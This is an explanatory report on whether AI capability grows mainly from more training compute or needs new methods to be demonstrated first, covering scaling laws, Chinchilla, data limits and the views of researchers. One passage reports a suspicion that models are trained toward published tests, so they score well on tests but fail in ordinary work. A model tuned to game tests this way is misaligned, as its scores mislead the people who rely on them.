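# Does AI capability come from more computing power, or must it be demonstrated before it can be scaled?

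## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Most of today's leading artificial intelligence systems are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer sets these parameters by running the program over enormous quantities of text, a process called training. Training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips at a time, housed in buildings called data centres. For several years each major model used far more computing power than the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, the gains were so consistent that people began to call them scaling laws, meaning fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

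Researchers disagree about whether more computing power is enough to build a machine that comes close to human ability across most intellectual work. A company may be able to keep getting closer by building data centres. Or someone may first have to find a new method and show that a machine can do such work at all before adding chips will help.

There are three main answers.

According to the view that capability comes from computing power, the known way of training models already produces general ability, and using larger computers produces more of it. Later techniques, on this view, mostly bring out abilities the model gained in the large training run.

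According to the view that AI capability must be demonstrated before it can be scaled, people have abilities that the known training method will not produce at any scale. So someone must first build a system that shows such an ability, even a small or expensive one, before data centres can be used to scale it up.

One view is that computing power and good methods depend on each other. On this view, computing power multiplies the value of a developer's method, so a poor method wastes it. But some of the best methods look unremarkable in small trials, and developers need a large computer to find out that they work.

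In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a clear version of the compute-led view. He describes AI development, in admittedly simplified terms, as building a large computer, using it to train a model on a large body of unstructured data, and then applying other techniques to elicit abilities already latent in the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has offered a similar rule of thumb. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) quotes him equating a model's intelligence roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it, so that each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by the same amount. Brock objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

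Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that making language models larger will not be enough to reach human-level AI. He and other sceptics have founded companies to pursue other approaches. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes their plans but says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The interdependent view has supporters at Forethought, a research organisation. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, including the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

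### Why the choice matters

If AI capability comes from more computing power, forecasters can predict much of its progress from the supply of chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks that supply. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, a pace that cannot last beyond the next few years without dramatic economic change. If computing power drives capability, progress should then slow as well. If a capability must be demonstrated before it can be scaled, the timing depends on a discovery that forecasters cannot predict from the supply of chips.

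A finding from November 2026 shows how far the two kinds of forecast can diverge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. A forecaster who watched only the size of training runs would therefore have missed the speed-up. METR's researchers guessed that help from AI itself was responsible, and METR warned that the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks.

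Investors face the same choice. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The Irish Times' *With €520bn expected to be invested in AI this year* (2026) asks whether general intelligence will emerge from today's systems if companies expand them far enough. If it will, the money buys progress directly; otherwise it buys larger systems that still lack general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, calls this a trillion-dollar bet on a confusion, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, told Dwarkesh Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the bet is attractive because enlarging a method that works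 is a low-risk way to spend, while nobody can promise what a research programme will return.

Regulators can choose which AI models to scrutinise by counting the operations used to train them. When Anthropic backed California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Such a threshold works well if capability follows compute. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year fell below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that the company has favoured a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and that McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

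### What a data centre does

In this report, compute means the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train, run or experiment with a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about a million billion (10¹⁵) of these a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the share of their maximum that they achieve is called their utilisation.

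Take a developer that runs 100,000 such chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The same run uses 216 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the run's cost between about $320 million and $650 million. They also assume 15% to 35% for the first stage of training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower connections, which suggests that 40% is a little generous for some hardware.

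Real training runs have been of similar or smaller size. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip was about a third as fast as an H100, so at the same utilisation GPT-4 would have taken about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the number in the example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

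A developer uses its chips to run experiments, to carry out the final training run that produces a released model, and to serve users. Denain and Wu estimate that of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for trials at various sizes, the generation of artificial training data, and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12%, respectively. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

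Serving users cost OpenAI about a further $1.8 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute spending. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, guesses that the share has since risen to half or more. Serving users competes with training and experiments for the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 2025 would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. He thought it would have been irresponsible to tie up that many chips for months when the company needed them for customers and experiments.

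A new data centre therefore lets a developer try more ideas as well as train bigger models. When a company with more chips produces a better model, the chips may have helped by making the training run larger or by helping researchers find a better training method. We can't tell how much each contributed from the company's total spending on compute.

### From pretraining to inference

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this trillions of times.

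The measure of success is loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, take its natural logarithm, and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over text that the model has not seen. Suppose the text reads "The kettle began to boil", and compare an early version of a model with a later one on the last three words:

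| Actual next word | Early probability | Early loss | Later probability | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| began | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| to | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| boil | 25% | 1.39 | 40% | 0.92 |
| Average | | 1.46 | | 1.01 |

A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. No real text is that predictable, and OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how low the loss can go. On its main test set, drawn from the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%, and then to 45% or more.

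Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss covers only the pretraining stage. He adds that the score depends on the test text and on how a developer cuts text into tokens, so a score of 0.8 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.8 at another.

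Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a math or programming problem, and may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer. A grader, often automatic, scores the answer. In the simple form of RL that Sutskever described to Patel, that single score is the training signal for every step, and the model learns nothing until it has finished the attempt. RL therefore needs a lot of compute, because each long attempt yields relatively little learning. A reasoning model is one trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering. This training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

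Inference means running the finished model. It also takes compute, and a developer can use more by having the model generate more reasoning before it answers or by running many copies on one problem. "More compute" can therefore mean a larger pretraining run, more RL or more inference, and a claim about one may not hold for the others.

### Recipes and demonstrations

Sutskever describes what developers scale up as a "recipe" in which they mix some compute and some data into a neural network of a certain size and get results. A recipe in this sense is a fixed combination of model design, data and training procedure that a developer can run at different sizes. A developer enlarges a recipe by running the same combination with more chips, text or parameters, and changes it by altering the combination, for instance by filtering the training text more carefully or adding a stage of RL.

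More compute and a better recipe can have the same visible effect, which is why people confuse them. Epoch AI describes a better recipe as one that needs less training compute to reach a given capability. If a change cuts the compute needed to a third, the 3 × 10²⁶ run above matches a run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations under the old recipe. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute. A single conversion factor works only when a change helps equally at every size, and some changes help large runs much more than small ones.

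A demonstration is the first system, at any size or cost, to show a given capability. It can come from enlarging an existing system or from changing the recipe. OpenAI regards GPT-2, from 2019, as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and credits better next-token prediction. Sceptics expect the abilities still missing to need a change of recipe. The dispute is often about which route produced a particular demonstration, and it is complicated by the fact that, according to Epoch AI, testing whether a new method works at scale often takes a lot of compute too.

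### "Human-level" and "approximation"

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that can match or exceed people at virtually any intellectual task. The term is loose enough that informed people disagree about whether the same models qualify. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had been achieved, using a modest definition, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered himself 70 to 80% of the way there.

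"Approximation" is the safer word because the resemblance to human ability is uneven. Brockman himself expects the coming AGI to be "jagged", and Patel's interview with Sutskever includes an example. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Yet the same models do very well on hard tests. "Approximation" means that a system comes close to people on certain tasks, and it leaves open whether the remaining gaps will shrink as the system grows.

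By late 2026, AI models already outperform humans at some tasks. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, and several companies have quickly produced further proofs. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports all this with some awe but finds the models still remarkably bad at writing.

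## The case that capability grows with compute

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He points out that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers tend to plan projects as if the amount they can afford will never change. On a fixed budget, the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But a few years later far more computation is available, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes the one built on expert knowledge.

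Sutton's examples come from four areas. Many chess researchers tried to capture how strong players understand a position, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical programs beat those built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed features, such as edges, for neural networks that learn their own.

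He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation, so the lesson concerns the choice of method as well as the size of the computer. In his account, programs built on human knowledge plateau, and mastering Go took self-play as well as search.

### The first scaling laws

Sutton told stories about who won. A team at the Chinese company Baidu had already begun to measure how much a learning system gains as it grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time. At each step they searched for the best model size and measured the error on data the system had not seen. The work took about 50 years of processor time.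 In all four areas the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and b sets how steeply the error falls. For German-to-English translation, b was about 0.13, so doubling the data cut the error by between 8% and 9%. Most earlier theory had predicted that b would be 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, doubling the data would have cut the error by 29%. Nobody could explain the gap, but the curves were regular enough to use for forecasting.

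Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, working largely at OpenAI, trained transformer language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

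The team also varied the shape of the network while keeping its number of parameters the same. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, a striking result for anyone who thought progress depended on clever design. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules.

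### Why GPT-3 mattered

In the same year, OpenAI tried a much larger model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3 as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and OpenAI trained it for longer on more text, from a wider variety of sources. Like GPT-2, it learned only to predict the next token.

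At the time, researchers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually had to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in GPT-3's prompt, without changing any of the model's parameters. To get a translation, they could write several English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let the model continue the text. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after several. The last score matched or beat those of models trained specifically for the test by other teams under the same conditions. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and add three-digit numbers, but it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and some that ask whether one sentence follows from another.

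"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results for eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Including examples in the prompt often helped the larger versions more than the smaller ones. Nobody had designed a mechanism for learning from these examples or trained the model to do it, so the improvement came from enlarging a text predictor, as someone who holds the compute-led view would expect.

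Before GPT-3, OpenAI had tried learning from examples in the prompt with GPT-2, which scored only 4% on another set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test whether this ability would grow with model size, so a sceptic can call GPT-2 the demonstration and GPT-3 the scaling. But GPT-2 was also a plain text predictor, so this reading does not show that a new ability needs a new kind of method. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples or recognising tasks from its training.

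### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence for a general theory of intelligence. The strong form of the theory holds that once researchers find one design that they can apply fairly uniformly and enlarge, they can simply train bigger networks on more varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on everything at once. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to the AI company DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, and large computers help them find and then enlarge each part.

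Gwern argues that predicting text can lead to something like understanding, and supports this by tracing how a model's error falls during training. The error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter and space is brings the error down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together takes it below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are harder and depend on keeping track of who is alive in a story, knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or working out what one character wants another to believe. People reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern argues that a model could match them only by handling all of this.

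These later gains look tiny when measured by average error. Gwern's example is a sentence in which a woman called Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Readers notice the wrong pronoun, but always getting it right, rather than guessing, lowers a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

A model might also lower its error by memorising. Gwern replies that memorising stops being the best way to do this once the data is varied enough. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, but it cannot store every sum on the internet, so with enough examples the procedure takes less space. He therefore argues that larger models and more varied text push training towards general methods, while small models learn shortcuts.

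Gwern had doubted the theory for years. Even if it was right, it might be useless in practice because it required more text than exists or an impossibly large model. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss was still falling as forecast at 175 billion parameters. He estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in the natural-log units that Kaplan used. In natural-log units, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. That makes his case slightly stronger, since the new ability came with a smaller improvement in prediction. He also expected developers to train models with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so his upper figure is the size of the 100,000-chip run described earlier. But he knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

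### A formula for loss

GPT-3 saw about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its parameters. This was in keeping with Kaplan's results, which implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and only double the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this wasted much of the compute. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with a formula:

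L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss after pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the model sees more.
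- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. A and B set the size of the two extra losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model performs roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token. A developer with a fixed C can therefore train a larger model only by using less text.

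The best compromise was to increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Kaplan's team had reached a different answer partly because of how they lowered the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training. Developers reduce it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, before the small final adjustments had improved the models. This made shorter training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

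DeepMind then tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

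Chinchilla makes a convenient worked example. Its compute was

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations,

and its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

If the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table shows the results of this increase and a second tenfold increase.

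| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss, published fit | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Predicted loss, corrected fit | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.89 |

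These losses are for general text, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's figures for its own code. The larger runs also fall well outside the range of models that Hoffmann's team used to fit the formula.

The last row of the table uses a correction from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Epoch AI. They recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's charts, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. The published ones implied about 70, which contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods and the design of Chinchilla itself.

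Under the corrected fit, the practical advice still holds, but further scaling helps slightly less. The corrected estimate of the lowest possible loss is higher, which puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above it, compared with 0.25 in the published fit. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07.

### From loss to intelligence

Altman's logarithmic rule of thumb comes from his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. The resources it refers to are mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He says a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains, and he cites the scaling laws as support.

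Altman's rule that every tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain does not quite match the scaling laws. In the table, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07 and the second by only 0.05. The rule does fit if intelligence depends on how much of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the floor, a developer removes. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the avoidable loss that remains, or 34% with the corrected constants. However, Altman does not make this argument or give a unit for intelligence.

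Pachocki, of OpenAI, gives a fuller argument for focusing on loss. He thinks the later techniques mostly draw on the intelligence of one pretrained predictor, which he also calls a compressor because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, a program can record that token in one bit; if the probability is one quarter, the program needs two bits. The better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file that can store it. To compress a large and varied body of text well, a model has to learn the regularities in it.

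He supports the claim with the order of events at OpenAI. Unplanned abilities appeared as loss fell, and the company later developed ways to bring them out. GPT-4, for example, could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning before OpenAI trained its first reasoning models. But he concedes that loss does not capture the large gains from such reasoning. Whether training drew out that ability or added to it is a separate question.

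### The laws hold the recipe fixed

The constants in a scaling law apply to one training method. A developer cannot use them to predict what a different method would achieve, or whether a missing ability will appear when the same method is scaled up.

The history of the scaling laws supports this objection. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would have to fail by 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, because their recommended recipe added training text too slowly to keep up with the predicted fall in loss. Training GPT-4 probably took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. By then Hoffmann's team had shown that developers should add text much faster, a change that removed the conflict and extended the range over which scaling could work.

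Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the change helped. Under the formula, Gopher's loss is 1.99. A model with Chinchilla's proportions would have reached that loss with about 30% of Gopher's compute, or about half with the corrected constants. The better proportions therefore had the same effect as using two to three times as much compute.

Defenders of the compute-led view can accept all this. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper. If that holds generally, a better method reduces error at every scale, but most of the further improvement still comes from scaling up. The finding rests on a handful of designs from 2017, though, and a method that helps large runs more than small ones would also change the slope. Sutton and Gwern never claimed that computing power was enough without a method. Gwern's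 strong hypothesis applies only once someone has found a design that scales. The two sides disagree about whether the transformer trained on text is that design or people still have to find another.

OpenAI's recent results are good evidence that pretraining still works, but they cannot show how much of the improvement more compute would have brought by itself. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the company's falling losses as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, though he would love to see them plotted against training compute rather than dates. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute together.

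### Returns shrink by construction

Under a power law, each additional unit of compute yields a smaller improvement, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. In the worked example, the first tenfold increase takes about 5 × 10²⁴ extra operations, and the second takes about 5 × 10²⁵ but yields less improvement. A developer that depends on scaling must keep multiplying its spending to keep improving at the same rate, and no company can do that forever.

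Altman replies in *Three Observations* by arguing that the value of intelligence to society grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises linearly, so ever-larger investments keep paying off. He offers no measurements to support this, but he does give figures for a related claim, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At the rate Altman gives for Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, hardware would have become only about twice as good in that time. Most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller models, better methods or lower profit margins, so it is weak evidence for building larger computers.

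Pachocki and Gwern reply that loss is a poor guide to value. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the average loss barely changes when a model gets the rare, difficult ones right, like the pronoun in the sentence about Janelle. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he expects these smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Kaplan's team made a similar point in 2020, comparing loss to economic growth, which can look smooth while particular technologies transform the economy.

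If the value of a given fall in loss keeps changing, as this reply implies, the formula can predict a larger model's loss very well and still be little help in predicting what the model will be able to do. The case for compute then depends on evidence about abilities, which the regularity of the curves cannot provide. The floor on loss is also uncertain. Besiroglu's team estimated it at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, which is large given that Chinchilla was already within 0.16 of the floor.

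### Text is finite

Scaling both halves of Hoffmann's formula requires more text as well as more chips. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, with figures since updated to 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of it is repetitive or of poor quality, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40%. But a model can learn something from the same text again, so they treated repeated training as multiplying the text's value by three to five. Using 20% of the text and a factor of four gives about 400 trillion tokens, close to their central estimate.

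The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace developers would use up the stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. They may run out sooner, because they often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with many users.

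At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens of text would support a model with 20 trillion parameters and a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 160 times the size of the 100,000-chip example. By the formula, the model's loss would be only 0.02 to 0.05 above the floor, depending on the constants used. Text would therefore run out at about the point where there was little left to gain from predicting it. This is only a rough guide, because it applies the formula far beyond the range of models it was based on. If Gwern is right that the last gains are the most valuable, even a reduction of 0.02 would be worth pursuing.

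Repeating text is the simplest way to extend the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others in which repeating text, or adding computer code, made up for losing as much as three-quarters of the text. But the benefit shrinks with each repetition, and the estimate of 400 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition. Developers can also train on images and video. Villalobos's team put the web's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, though a model may learn less about reasoning or language from a token of video than from a token of prose.

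Synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from, has no such limit. Villalobos and colleagues think it could support further progress, as could methods that learn more from each token. Synthetic data also suits the compute-led view, because developers can use computing power to produce training material. But it is hard to ensure that a model learns anything from this text that it could not already produce. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" on the podcast page for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

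Reinforcement learning can create new training material from a model's own attempts. An outside check scores the attempts, and the model learns from the high-scoring ones to do things it did not reliably do before. The Go programs that Sutton admired improved this way by playing against themselves, with the rules of the game determining the winner. Work in programming and mathematics can also be checked automatically, but much other work cannot, so a shortage of text would slow some abilities more than others.

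Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people. In 2019, Sutton wrote that he wanted machines that could discover things as people do, rather than machines that contain people's discoveries. Models trained to predict human writing use computation on the scale he recommended, but they learn from the kind of material he hoped to do without.

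## The case that a capability must be demonstrated before it can be scaled

Others share Sutton and Javed's view that current models lack something a larger data centre cannot supply. The argument is that more compute makes a training recipe do more of what it already does, so a recipe that contributes nothing towards an ability will still contribute nothing with a hundred times the compute. People have some abilities that no AI system of any size has shown. On this view, someone must find a method that works for those abilities before there is anything to scale.

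A small model may have an ability that is too weak for a test to detect, and enlarging the model may be enough to strengthen it. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, although a sceptic in 2019 could reasonably have said that the much smaller GPT-2 could not. A critic of scaling therefore has to show that a model lacks an ability altogether, which a low test score does not establish.

The argument has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that present methods will never produce human-level AI, however much compute developers use. A single human-level model trained by those methods would refute this forecast. The weak version is that each major advance so far began as an inexpensive demonstration that developers then scaled up, and that later advances will probably begin the same way. Someone can accept the weak version and still think that compute matters enormously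 once the demonstration exists.

### Sutskever on what is missing

Sutskever told Patel that AI researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up one method, pretraining, from about 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He believes another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything.

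That forecast will take time to test. If training runs grew fourfold a year, the pace Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's total computing power, they would take a little over three years to reach 100 times their November 2025 level.

Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He compares two students who enter programming contests, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are more like the first. Developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them. He suspects that they also choose RL tasks with published tests in mind, which would help explain why models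 do so well on tests but make mistakes in ordinary work.

Sutskever thinks evolution only partly explains why people learn quickly. He accepts that it prepared them for sight and movement, and guesses that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped people for them, and he thinks people are still much better than models at learning both. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, which proves that such a method is possible.

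The inference is reasonable but could be wrong. People may learn mathematics using abilities that evolved for language or navigation, which would still give them an inherited advantage. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. If they do, a lack of compute explains part of the gap that seems to come from a missing method.

Sutskever has ideas about the method but declines to describe them, so nobody outside his company, Safe Superintelligence, can judge them. He does discuss one improvement, a value function, which is a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going. A model could use it to detect that an approach is failing long before getting a final score. He expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but says developers could achieve the same results without them, only more slowly. So by his account, value functions would reduce the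 compute needed but would not supply the missing ability.

Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Rising test scores therefore do not count against his view, but it is hard to know what evidence would until he says what is missing.

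### Other accounts of the gap

LeCun comes closer to the strong version when he denies that developers can reach human-level AI "just by scaling" language models. The news outlet Transformer uses driving to illustrate his concern. A teenager in Florida must log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation, and still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason.

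LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. While a language model predicts the next token, a JEPA system converts images or sound into compressed summaries that leave out unimportant detail, and makes its predictions in terms of those summaries. LeCun hopes such a system can learn how the world works from observation. He also hopes a second system can use the first to try out actions before taking them, and learn from the consequences of those it takes.

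Meta has demonstrated part of this on a small scale. A robot running V-JEPA 2, one version of the design, learned to follow commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to extend the approach to abstract planning, such as breaking the goal of entering a new market into steps. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

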